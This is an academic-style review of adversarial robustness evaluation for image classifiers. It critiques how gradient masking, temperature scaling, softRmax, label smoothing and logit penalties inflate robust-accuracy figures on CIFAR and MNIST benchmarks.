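Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of these signs can still be masking gradients. Two of the nine defences showed no masking. One was adversarial training with PGD, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when perturbations were limited to a maximum norm of about 8/255.

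"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" presents a general attack on networks with a layer whose gradient is missing or useless. The attack runs the network as usual to compute the output, but replaces the layer with a similar, differentiable function when it computes the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is usually good enough to find adversarial examples.

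### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Evaluators wanted an attack that would work without knowing how a defence had scaled its logits. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) for AutoAttack:

DLR = −(z_c − largest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Shifting or rescaling all the logits leaves this ratio unchanged. The cat picture has a DLR of −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1) = −0.67, whether its logits are 4, 2 and 1 or 400, 200 and 100. The value is positive exactly when another class has the largest logit, so an attack that maximises it moves towards a wrong label.

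The denominator needs the third-largest logit, so the DLR needs at least three classes. With the second-largest logit instead, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and have zero gradient.

The numerator of the DLR, the logit margin, avoids the rounding problem on its own because it contains no exponentials. Its scale doesn't affect attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, but attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's weigh the loss against the size of the perturbation, so they have to search for the right constant for each image. The DLR removes this dependence on scale.

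AutoAttack's standard version uses a targeted form of the DLR:

−(z_c − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4))),

where t is the target class. It tries nine targets per image, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class.

The choice of loss matters even for networks that do not mask gradients. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked adversarially trained networks using AutoAttack's version of PGD with several losses. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at 8/255 for two networks of the same design. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

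| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 272 |
| DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67 | 39.00 | 276 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55 | 43.01 | 274 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29 | 38.81 | 1,938 |

Attacks that use cross-entropy alone overestimate robust accuracy by at least 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. The best low-compute combination uses cross-entropy only to initialise the attack. Al-Najjar and Jelasity lowered the CIFAR-10 robust accuracy estimate further, to 67.44%, by adding a few early steps with a targeted loss, which required almost no extra computation.

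### The 2025 temperature study

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks at temperatures between 0.1 and 100, without distillation. They reported that high temperatures greatly improve robustness to untargeted attacks. After training, the networks ran at temperature 1, as with defensive distillation, and the attacks also used temperature 1.

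The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of their ResNet-50 networks, which they trained without adversarial examples. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. Both attacks had a maximum-norm limit of 8/255.

| Training temperature | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 0 | 27.79 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
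| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At T = 100, PGD lowered the accuracy by less than one point. If 94.29% were the true robust accuracy, this network would be more than 20 points above the best one on RobustBench.

The most likely explanation, which Xuan and colleagues do not propose, is that the gradients rounded to zero. If the correct logit typically leads by 7 after division by the training temperature T, it leads by 70 before division at T = 10 and by 210 at T = 30. Without the division, the other classes' probabilities are around 10^−31 and 10^−91. 32-bit arithmetic can represent the first, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign, but the second rounds to zero. Any typical lead between about 3.5 and 8.7 would produce the same jump between T = 10 and T = 30. A gradual change in the decision boundaries would be unlikely to raise robust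 accuracy from 0.56% to 91.09% in one step while accuracy under the other attack rose by less than four points.

Two other results fit this explanation. Xuan and colleagues plotted the logits before and after PGD and found them nearly identical at high training temperatures, as they would be if the attack had barely moved the image. The jump was also smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset on which the networks are probably less certain. Accuracy under PGD on that dataset rose from 2.59% at T = 10 to 49.45% at T = 30, with a clean accuracy of 63.60%.

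The jump came at a lower temperature for a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset. Its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0% at T = 1 and 89.07% at T = 10. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic could explain this only if the correct logit, after division by the training temperature, typically exceeded every other logit by about 9 or more. Such margins are plausible for a network with 98% accuracy, but Xuan and colleagues do not report them. An attack in 64-bit arithmetic, or on logits divided by the training temperature, would show whether rounding explains the jump in each kind of network.

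Xuan and colleagues offer a different account. They found that networks trained at high temperatures place an image's features at nearly equal distances from the weight vectors of all the wrong classes. An untargeted attack is then pulled towards all these classes at once, without a clear direction. They also write that the attack's gradients are "not attenuated" because the attack runs at temperature 1. But the formula p_k − y_k implies that they are attenuated, because the enlarged logits saturate softmax at temperature 1. Later, they name small gradients as a second reason for the robustness.

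The figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack are lower at high temperatures, but they are not reliable either. At T = 1, this attack left 19.19% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left none. True robust accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure from any attack, so at T = 10 it is at most 0.56%, even though the Carlini-Wagner figure is 39.79%. The 37.32% at T = 100 is also only an upper limit, and probably well above the true robust accuracy.

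Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also exclude the DLR attack and FAB, arguing that both effectively target one wrong class. The vulnerability to targeted attacks undermines most of the security claim, because an attacker who wants any wrong label can run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep whichever succeeds, as AutoAttack does.

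Training temperature has some effect on the weights. At temperature T, the derivative of the training loss with respect to each logit is (p_k − y_k)/T, with p_k computed at that temperature. For the cat picture's logits, training at T = 1 pushes the dog logit down 2.7 times as hard as the truck logit. At T = 4 the ratio is 1.3. A high temperature therefore spreads learning more evenly over the wrong classes, at least until the logits have grown in proportion to it. The benefits that don't depend on an attack's gradients were small. Clean accuracy rose from 94.26% to 95.41% at T = 10, and accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise or blur, rose from 72.53% to 74.93% at T = 30.

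### Temperature on the clean half of adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their loss had one term for clean images and one for attacked images, and they divided the logits by T only in the clean term.

| Temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.98 | 35.93 |
| 1 | 85.67 | 42.63 |
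| 10 | 81.71 | 40.95 |
| 30 | 82.62 | 44.96 |
| 50 | 83.75 | 48.61 |
| 70 | 84.28 | 49.16 |
| 100 | 84.27 | 48.53 |

Saturation is a less likely explanation here. The attacked images go through softmax at temperature 1 during training, so training does not push the network to enlarge its logits by a factor of T. The improvement from 42.63% to 49.16% may well be real, although Xuan and colleagues tested it only with PGD-20.

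The gain may have little to do with temperature, however. Dividing the logits by 70 also divides the gradient of the clean term by 70, so clean images barely affect the weights. Training is then close to the usual form of adversarial training, which uses only attacked images. Multiplying the clean term by a small constant might produce the same gain, but Xuan and colleagues did not test this.

### Activations that saturate by design

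A targeted attack gets around defensive distillation because the derivative for the target's logit stays close to −1. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to remove this gradient too. They passed the logits through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before applying softmax. A second version used tanh, which maps to values between −1 and 1. They trained the networks with a high temperature inside this function and removed the temperature when running them.

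If a_k is the sigmoid of z_k, the derivative of the loss becomes

∂J/∂z_k = (p_k − y_k) · a_k(1 − a_k).

Training at a high temperature makes the logits so large that a_k is almost exactly 0 or 1. The last factor is then close to zero for every class, whatever the attacker's target. Tuna and colleagues say openly that they train this way to mask the gradients.

This output layer's probabilities look very cautious only because softmax receives a narrow range of values. With ten classes, softmax over values between 0 and 1 can never give a class a probability above 0.232, and with tanh the limit is 0.45. The probabilities do not move towards 1/K for unfamiliar inputs. When the values entering softmax saturate, the gradient vanishes even though p_k − y_k is far from zero for the correct class.

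Tuna and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a training temperature of 50. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded. Perturbations were limited to 6/255 in the maximum norm, or 1.596 in the Euclidean norm for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.58 | 13.85 | 4.04 | 1.70 |
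| BIM | 96.75 | 15.11 | 3.07 | 1.14 |
| BIM, targeted | 68.16 | 73.07 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 100 | 3.08 | 1.75 |

These results show two of the five warning signs. With both sigmoid and tanh, the one-step FGSM succeeded more often than the iterative BIM. Doubling the limit from 3/255 to 6/255 also barely changed FGSM's success rate, which went from 4.07% to 4.04% with sigmoid and from 1.64% to 1.70% with tanh. There is a related contradiction in the results for the distilled network, where targeted BIM reached its chosen class for 73.07% of the images, but untargeted BIM, for which any wrong class counts, succeeded for only 15.11%.

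Apart from ties caused by rounding, sigmoid and tanh preserve the order of the logits. An attacker can therefore remove the activation and apply the DLR loss to the raw logits, or keep it in the forward pass and skip it when computing the gradient, as in the general attack of Athalye and colleagues. Tuna and colleagues tried neither approach. They mention that Square Attack can break defences that mask gradients, but they did not run it or any decision-based attack, so the low success rates in their table are weak evidence of how far the images lie from the decision boundary.

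## Tests of softRmax under attack

SoftRmax's gradients can point an attack in the wrong direction, although they do not round to zero as saturated softmax gradients do. Raising the loss pushes some images into the "tail", where the logits are far from every class's unit vector but the label is still correct. Wang and Loog count this misdirection as one of two reasons for softRmax's robustness, along with a wider margin.

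### Which way the loss rises

For two classes whose logits sum to 1, softRmax gives the correct class a probability of 1/2 + m/(m² + 1), where m is the logit margin.

| Logit margin | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 4.41 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

At a margin of 1, the logits equal the unit vector of the correct class, and both the loss and its gradient are zero. The loss rises as the margin moves away from 1 in either direction. An attack that raises the loss therefore moves an image towards the decision boundary if its margin is between 0 and 1, but away from the boundary if its margin is above 1. In the latter case, the loss climbs towards 0.69 and the label doesn't change.

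Suppose an image has a margin of 1.2 and the attacker can change the margin by up to 2. FGSM raises the margin to 3.2, where the loss is 0.24 and the label stays correct. Lowering the margin to −0.8 would have changed the label and produced a loss of 4.41. Fifty small steps do no better than one large one, because each step raises the margin further. This cannot happen with softmax in a two-class problem, because a higher loss always means a smaller margin.

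With more classes, the attack can also push the logits in a direction other than towards a rival class. Near the correct class's unit vector e_c, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits z is approximately (K − 1)(z − e_c), so it points directly away from e_c, in whatever direction the logits already deviate.

Targeted attacks restore the gradient for a saturated softmax, but they do not solve this problem. With ten classes and logits 0.1 away from e_c, the negative gradient of the target's loss has a component of length 19 pointing away from e_c and one of length 1.4 pointing towards the target. In the two-class example, moving from a margin of 1.2 to 3.2 raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.008 to 0.22, so a targeted attack also tends to move into the tail.

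An attacker can avoid the problem by computing the loss through ordinary softmax, which gives the same labels. At the unit vector, with ten classes, the derivative of the softmax loss is −0.77 with respect to the correct logit and 0.085 with respect to each of the others. The attack therefore lowers the correct logit and raises the others.

Wang (2024), in *Sensitivities and where to find them*, suggests changing the power of the distance to control how quickly confidence drops in the tail, and expects a higher power to make it drop faster. With inverse powers of the distance, a higher power makes it drop more slowly. At a margin of 3, the correct class has a probability of 0.80 with a power of 2 and 0.94 with a power of 4. With either power, the loss is zero at the unit vector and rises beyond it, so changing the power would not correct the gradient's direction.

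### The 2022 results

Wang and Loog trained pairs of networks that differed only in the output function. For MNIST they used a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. For CIFAR-10 they trained VGG16 from random weights, and for CIFAR-100 they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They used no extra data augmentation and no adversarial training.

The tests used FGSM and ten steps of BIM to attack the networks. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in percent with softmax, then with softRmax. The row "MNIST, 3 and 7" is for networks that distinguish only these two digits.

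| Dataset | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | 99.75 / 99.95 | 77.18 / 95.88 | 71.64 / 94.90 | 0.24 / 66.24 |
| MNIST | 96.80 / 97.78 | 48.30 / 75.55 | 53.49 / 69.73 | 0.02 / 33.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.31 / 80.28 | 17.62 / 49.93 | 10.39 / 44.25 | 4.83 / 18.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.43 / 61.04 | 11.23 / 19.31 | 1.94 / 9.06 | 0.05 / 2.16 |

SoftRmax was more accurate under every attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under BIM at 0.1, it raised accuracy from 10.39% to 44.25%. Wang and Loog write that softRmax can outperform defences based on attention mechanisms on the CIFAR datasets, but they do not compare it with adversarial training.

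BIM is a fairly weak attack in this form. With ten steps, a pixel reaches the full limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. This may be why the softmax network on MNIST was more accurate under BIM at 0.1 than under the one-step FGSM. PGD usually takes larger steps, so a pixel can still reach the limit after its gradient changes sign.

To rule out gradient obfuscation, Wang and Loog increased the number of BIM steps on CIFAR-10. Accuracy levelled off, and softRmax remained much more accurate than softmax. But this check cannot detect the problem in the two-class example, where extra steps only move the image further into the tail.

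### How large the perturbations were

Torchattacks, a software library of adversarial attacks, by default lets FGSM change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the usual limit. If Wang and Loog used the same scale, their ε of 0.1 is more than three times as large. An accuracy of 44.25% under changes that large would be exceptionally high for a network without adversarial training.

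However, Ingendaa reports that their published code standardises the images by subtracting the mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If ε applies after this step, a given ε allows a smaller change to the original pixels. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 thesis specifies which scale ε refers to.

The size of the attack depends heavily on whether ε applies to standardised pixels, as conversions with common constants show. A PyTorch example on CoCalc uses a standard deviation of 0.3081 for MNIST, so an ε of 0.1 on standardised pixels is 7.9/255 on the usual scale, and 0.3 is 23.6/255. For colour images, SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* uses standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so 0.1 becomes about 5.7/255 and 0.3 about 17/255. The CIFAR-10 result at 0.1 may therefore be for an attack somewhat smaller than the standard one if the pixels were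 standardised, or more than three times as large if they were not.

### The average-sample attack

Wang and Loog designed another attack to separate the effect of the tail from that of a wider margin. It computes the average training image of each class and changes an image x of class y by

x′ = x + ε · sign(average of target class − average of class y).

The attack uses no gradients and changes every image of a class in the same way for a given target, so it should be weaker than a white-box attack, which adapts to each image. They reason that if it succeeds more often than the gradient attack on softRmax, the tail must be misdirecting the gradient attack.

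With softRmax, the white-box attack was not the strongest attack for eight of the ten MNIST digits. For images of the digit 3, it reduced accuracy to 51.73%, while the average-sample attack reduced it to 37.77%. With softmax, the white-box attack was the strongest for every digit. The table gives the mean accuracy over the ten digits under three targeted attacks.

| Attack | Softmax | SoftRmax |
|---|---|---|
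| White-box | 10.9 | 52.0 |
| Transfer | 33.4 | 62.6 |
| Average-sample | 25.0 | 47.8 |

The average-sample result is the best evidence in the 2022 paper for a real gain in robustness. The perturbations depend only on the images, so they were the same for both networks, and softRmax kept nearly twice the accuracy. This suggests that softRmax has a wider margin in the directions the attack uses, though an attacker could choose other directions.

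The same result shows that softRmax's white-box score overstates its robustness. Taking the more successful attack for each digit lowers the mean to 45.6%, which is still only an upper limit on its robustness. A gradient-free attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the standard warning signs of gradient masking.

Wang and Loog reject that explanation because the transfer attack was weaker than the white-box attack. But for the digit 2, the transfer attack was stronger, leaving an accuracy of 50.42% compared with 54.00% under the white-box attack. They also do not specify which output function they used in the substitute network that produced the transferred images. If it was softRmax, the substitute's gradients could have the same problem as the target's.

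### The magnitude-margin ratio

Wang and Loog tried to measure the margin more directly with a quantity they call the magnitude-margin ratio. To make networks with different logit scales comparable, they divide the size of the gradient by the logit margin:

R = m / M,

where m is the average size of the gradient per pixel value and M is the logit margin. A sign attack of size ε on n pixel values changes the logit margin by about εmn. When εmn/M exceeds 1, the change is large enough to flip the label.

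For a linear classifier, this is exact if m refers to the gradient of the difference between the two logits. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, m was 0.05 and M was 2, so R is 0.025. With 3,072 pixel values, the label changes at ε = 1/(0.025 × 3,072) = 0.013, the same maximum-norm margin found before. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change R.

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, softRmax networks had lower ratios than softmax networks, which Wang and Loog take as evidence of wider margins. In a deep network, though, R uses the gradient only at the original image. If the logits are nearly flat there but change steeply a short distance away, R would greatly overestimate the margin. Training with softRmax may encourage this, because it pulls the logits of all images in a class towards a single point.

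### The 2024 replication

Ingendaa repeated the experiments and added Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The replication isn't fully independent, because Loog supervised the thesis. An important difference from the original is that Ingendaa started from a version of VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet, because training it from random weights did not work well with either output function.

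The table again gives accuracy with softmax, then with softRmax.

| Dataset | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.1 | BIM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | 99.80 / 99.95 | 99.26 / 99.31 | 99.26 / 99.17 | 95.39 / 91.91 |
| MNIST | 98.95 / 99.14 | 96.48 / 95.91 | 92.25 / 59.32 | 43.77 / 12.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.30 / 94.61 | 36.71 / 60.30 | 47.46 / 63.53 | 6.89 / 28.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.22 / 88.68 | 25.57 / 59.92 | 6.32 / 50.97 | 0.60 / 21.76 |
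| CIFAR-100 | 57.67 / 56.70 | 11.30 / 17.98 | 2.24 / 8.96 | 0.27 / 2.72 |

The CIFAR results are close to those in the 2022 paper, but on MNIST the ranking of the two networks is reversed. Under BIM at 0.1, the softmax network kept an accuracy of 92.25%, while softRmax fell to 59.32%. The softmax result differs most from the 2022 paper, which reported an accuracy of only 53.49% for that network under the same attack.

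A different pixel scale could explain part of this discrepancy. If Wang and Loog applied ε to pixels between 0 and 1 and Ingendaa applied it to standardised pixels, 0.1 in the original corresponds to about 0.32 in the replication. But Ingendaa's softmax network still had 82.23% accuracy under FGSM at 0.3, compared with 48.30% at 0.1 in the original. Differences in training probably matter too. Neither study reports results from repeated training runs, so the effect of the random starting weights is unknown.

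Ingendaa also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of BIM instead of 10, at ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell from 50.97% to 26.28% with softRmax and from 6.32% to 0.57% with softmax. Ingendaa takes the remaining gap between softRmax and softmax as strong evidence against gradient obfuscation. But the extra steps removed almost half of softRmax's accuracy, so the ten-step attack greatly overestimated its robustness. Its true accuracy under attack could be even lower than the 50-step figure, particularly if the gradients of some images lead away from the decision boundary.

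### Attacks with a substitute network

The white-box and transfer attacks were both targeted versions of FGSM. For the targeted attacks, Ingendaa averaged the accuracy over every wrong class as the target. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.5 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 for the CIFAR datasets. The table lists accuracy with softmax, then with softRmax.

| Dataset | White-box | Transfer | Average-sample |
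|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.17 / 82.52 | 84.05 / 85.50 | 92.73 / 82.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.70 / 42.24 | 62.10 / 59.40 | 78.66 / 74.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.30 / 50.57 | 44.09 / 41.18 | 82.03 / 82.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.21 / 15.88 | 13.70 / 14.49 | 47.72 / 48.29 |

Under the white-box attack, softRmax was ahead of softmax on all four datasets, by 38 points on CIFAR-10. Under the transfer attack, the two differed by at most 3 points, and softmax was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

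The transfer attack was also stronger than the white-box attack against softRmax on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 41.18% rather than 50.57%. It was stronger on CIFAR-100 too, but by a smaller margin. The white-box figures therefore overstate softRmax's robust accuracy on both datasets. Against softmax, the white-box attack was stronger on every dataset.

These results depend partly on the substitute network. The 2022 paper did not say which output function the substitute should use, so Ingendaa gave it another one from the original authors' code, named "conservative softmax monotone". A different substitute might favour one of the two targets. Still, if softRmax had moved the CIFAR-10 boundary much further from most images, it should also have had some advantage against the transferred perturbations.

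The average-sample attack did not support a wider margin either. On MNIST, where it had provided the best evidence for one in 2022, softmax now did better than softRmax by 10 points. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered each network's accuracy by only about 6 points, so it was too weak to show much about the margin.

### DeepFool and the Boundary Attack

Ingendaa added two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation needed to change the label. DeepFool uses the gradients of the logits and never computes the softRmax loss. At each step it treats the logits as linear and makes the shortest move to the nearest boundary under that approximation, until the label changes. The Boundary Attack is decision-based and uses no gradients.

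The table gives the average perturbation length as a fraction of the image's Euclidean length, first for softmax and then for softRmax. Larger values suggest greater robustness.

| Dataset | DeepFool | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 7 | 0.163 / 0.213 | 0.239 / 0.103 |
| MNIST | 0.153 / 0.193 | 0.132 / 0.104 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0441 / 0.0507 | 0.0426 / 0.0461 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0156 / 0.0799 | not available |
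| CIFAR-100 | 0.0135 / 0.247 | not available |

SoftRmax does better against DeepFool on every dataset, requiring perturbations five times as long on CIFAR-10 and 18 times as long on CIFAR-100. Ingendaa gives the CIFAR-100 increase as more than 20,000%, but the perturbation lengths imply about 1,700%. The tail of softRmax cannot have misdirected DeepFool, so the longer perturbations look like evidence that training moved the decision boundaries.

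But DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary when the logits are flat near the image. Suppose the logit margin is 1 and falls by 0.5 per unit of distance at first, then by 3 per unit after a distance of 0.2. The boundary is at a distance of 0.5. DeepFool extrapolates the initial slope and moves the image by 2. The label has changed at that point, so it stops and reports a perturbation four times as long as necessary.

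Something like this may have happened on CIFAR-100, where DeepFool took fewer steps on average with softRmax than with softmax (3.28 versus 4.18) but produced much larger perturbations. Ingendaa also suspects that complex decision boundaries could make DeepFool use larger perturbations than necessary.

The MNIST results show the same pattern. The Boundary Attack found shorter perturbations than DeepFool did, by 14% for the softmax network and 46% for softRmax. As a result, softRmax looked more robust than softmax under DeepFool but less robust under the Boundary Attack. The comparison is rough because the Boundary Attack covered only 500 images, while DeepFool covered 10,000.

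SoftRmax showed no consistent benefit under the Boundary Attack. On Fashion-MNIST, it did 8% better by the relative length of the perturbations but 4% worse by their mean squared error. For the digits 3 and 7, the relative length was 57% lower with softRmax, but the mean squared error was 82% higher. A few very large perturbations, or a difference in pixel scale between the two runs, could make these two measures of perturbation size conflict.

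Ingendaa could not complete the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, where softRmax's white-box gains are largest, so the most useful comparison is missing. The attack needed at least 45,000 steps per image on the greyscale datasets and many more on colour images.

### Whether softRmax masks gradients

Wang and Loog define gradient obfuscation as an unnecessarily rough loss surface, on which attacks get stuck in local optima. By this definition, softRmax does not obfuscate gradients, because its loss rises smoothly towards the tail, which they argue is the right direction for an attack. Ingendaa agrees, although the black-box results in the thesis fail the original paper's test for ruling out obfuscation.

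Under the wider definition, gradient masking occurs when gradients fail to lead to adversarial examples that exist, even if the loss surface is smooth. Raising the loss helps an attacker only if it leads to a wrong label. SoftRmax therefore masks the gradient where following the loss leads into the tail while a wrong label is within reach in another direction.

The two-class example fits even the narrower definition better than it first appears to. The attack ends at a loss of 0.24, but a loss of 4.41 is available within the same limit on the other side of the unit vector. The attack is therefore stuck at a local maximum, even though the surface is smooth.

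Ingendaa concludes that softRmax's robustness comes mainly from its polynomial tail, and that the black-box experiments show no benefit from a wider margin. If so, most of the gain in robustness would disappear once an attacker stopped using the softRmax loss. There may still be a smaller real gain, as both the DeepFool results and the original average-sample results suggest.

The clearest test would be PGD on the logit margin, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1 and several random starts per image. Neither Wang and Loog nor Ingendaa ran such an attack or used AutoAttack. An evaluator who runs AutoAttack on a softRmax network should give it the raw logits, so that it computes the cross-entropy through softmax. The test would also need several training runs per output function, because two softmax networks of nominally the same design kept 53% and 92% of their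 MNIST predictions correct under nominally the same attack.

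## Label smoothing and penalties on large logits

Like SoftRmax, label smoothing gives the logits a finite target, but it does so by changing the training labels rather than replacing softmax. Related methods add a loss term that penalizes large logits. Label smoothing and logit penalties add almost no computation and have produced high accuracies under standard gradient attacks, but most of these accuracies fell sharply under stronger attacks.

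### The target margin of label smoothing

An ordinary training label assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Softmax reaches these values only at infinite logit margins. Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The correct class then has a target probability of 1 − α + α/K, and every other class has α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.1, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

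The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. Since the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, the correct logit must then exceed every other logit by

ln((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)) = ln(K(1 − α)/α + 1).

With ten classes, this target margin is 4.51 for α = 0.1, 2.40 for α = 0.5 and 0.75 for α = 0.9. Larger margins raise the loss again. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, measured logits between about −0.08 and 0.7 in networks with α = 0.9, close to the predicted spread. Without smoothing, the logits ranged from −5 to 15. (Some researchers spread α over only the K − 1 wrong classes, which gives a target margin of 4.39 for α = 0.1.)

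Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) proved in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If α is spread evenly over the wrong classes only, the penalty is α times the difference between the correct logit and the average of the others. They also proposed distributing α unevenly. For example, giving all of it to the wrong class with the highest logit penalises the logit margin. Their "adversarial label smoothing" gives all of it to the class with the lowest logit.

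Goibert and Dohmatob report that label smoothing made networks more robust to FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. All four attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could explain these results, but it cannot explain their toy example, because the best attack on the linear classifier used there is known exactly.

In the example, each feature follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is positive for one class and negative for the other. The features differ in strength, but the most accurate classifier gives them all equal weight. A maximum-norm attack shifts every feature by ε towards the other class, so using weak features, whose means are closer to zero than ε, lowers accuracy under attack. For ten features and ε = 0.3, Goibert and Dohmatob's formulas give an accuracy under attack of 67% for the most accurate classifier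 and 85% for the most robust linear one, which ignores the weak features. Adversarial label smoothing gave stronger features larger weights and improved accuracy under attack, especially for small α. Label smoothing can therefore move the decision boundary in a way that improves robustness, at least in a simple model with overlapping classes.

### Squeezing, pairing and bounding the logits

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three other penalties. Logit squeezing adds (λ/2)‖z‖² to the loss, where z is the logit vector and λ sets the penalty's strength. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of an attacked copy, so it needs adversarial examples during training.

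Logit squeezing also has a finite target. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) showed that the loss is lowest when the correct logit is (1 − p_c)/λ and every other logit is −p_k/λ, where p_c and p_k are the softmax probabilities of the correct class and of class k. Solving these equations for ten classes gives a margin of 3.78 for λ = 0.05 and 1.49 for λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the correct class has a probability of only 0.33.

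Kanai and colleagues also tried to limit the logits with a bounded function just before softmax. Tanh is unsuitable because the loss keeps falling as its inputs grow, even though its outputs stay between −1 and 1. In their CIFAR-10 tests, networks with large inputs to tanh were easy to attack despite their small logits. They therefore designed a function with a finite maximum:

g(z) = 2(zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²) − 1,

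where σ is the sigmoid function. It rises to about 1.20 at z = 2.40 and then falls back towards 1. A fixed constant γ multiplies the result, so the target margin is about 2.4γ. When Kanai and colleagues let the network learn γ, the logits could grow again and the gain in robustness disappeared.

Unlike softRmax, this bounded logit function does not always preserve the order of its inputs. An input of 2.4 gives 1.20, while an input of 10 gives 1.00, so the function can change the predicted label. This rarely mattered in practice. Replacing the function with tanh after ordinary training left the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 at 94.58%.

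In *Distribution-restrained Softmax Loss for the Model Robustness*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) later penalised the probabilities directly by adding the distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution to the loss. They reported better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but tested only against PGD.

### Margin, gradient and distance

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) looked to adversarial training to explain why smaller logits should make a network more robust. They estimated the smallest perturbation, measured in the maximum norm, that changes a label by applying the formula for a linear classifier to deep networks, replacing the weights with the gradients of the logits at the original image.

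This distance grows if the margin increases or the gradients shrink. It also grows if the two gradients become more alike, because a perturbation that lowers the correct logit then lowers the competing logit too. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces the logit margin but reduces the gradients much more. They suspected that the two changes were linked, so that penalizing the logits might also shrink the gradients, without the extra computation of adversarial training.

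However, logits can shrink without any change in robustness. For example, dividing all the weights and biases of a linear classifier by ten shrinks the margin and the gradients equally, so the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. A smaller margin is useful only if the logits' sensitivity to the input falls by a larger factor than the margin does.

Kanai and colleagues make a related argument based on Lipschitz constants. They prove that a network that fit the ordinary labels perfectly would have infinite logits and no finite Lipschitz constant, whereas label smoothing and logit squeezing keep the optimal logits finite. But a certificate depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and these methods limit the margin too. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question why small logits can improve robustness.

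Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST results show that the penalties alone are not enough for robustness. Label smoothing by itself slightly reduced robustness, because the smaller margin cancelled out the benefit of the smaller gradients. Under 40 steps of PGD with a maximum-norm limit of 0.3, a network with α = 0.2 classified none of the test images correctly. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the training images raised its accuracy to 76.81%, while noise without smoothing gave only about 11%. Adversarial training reached 93.20%.

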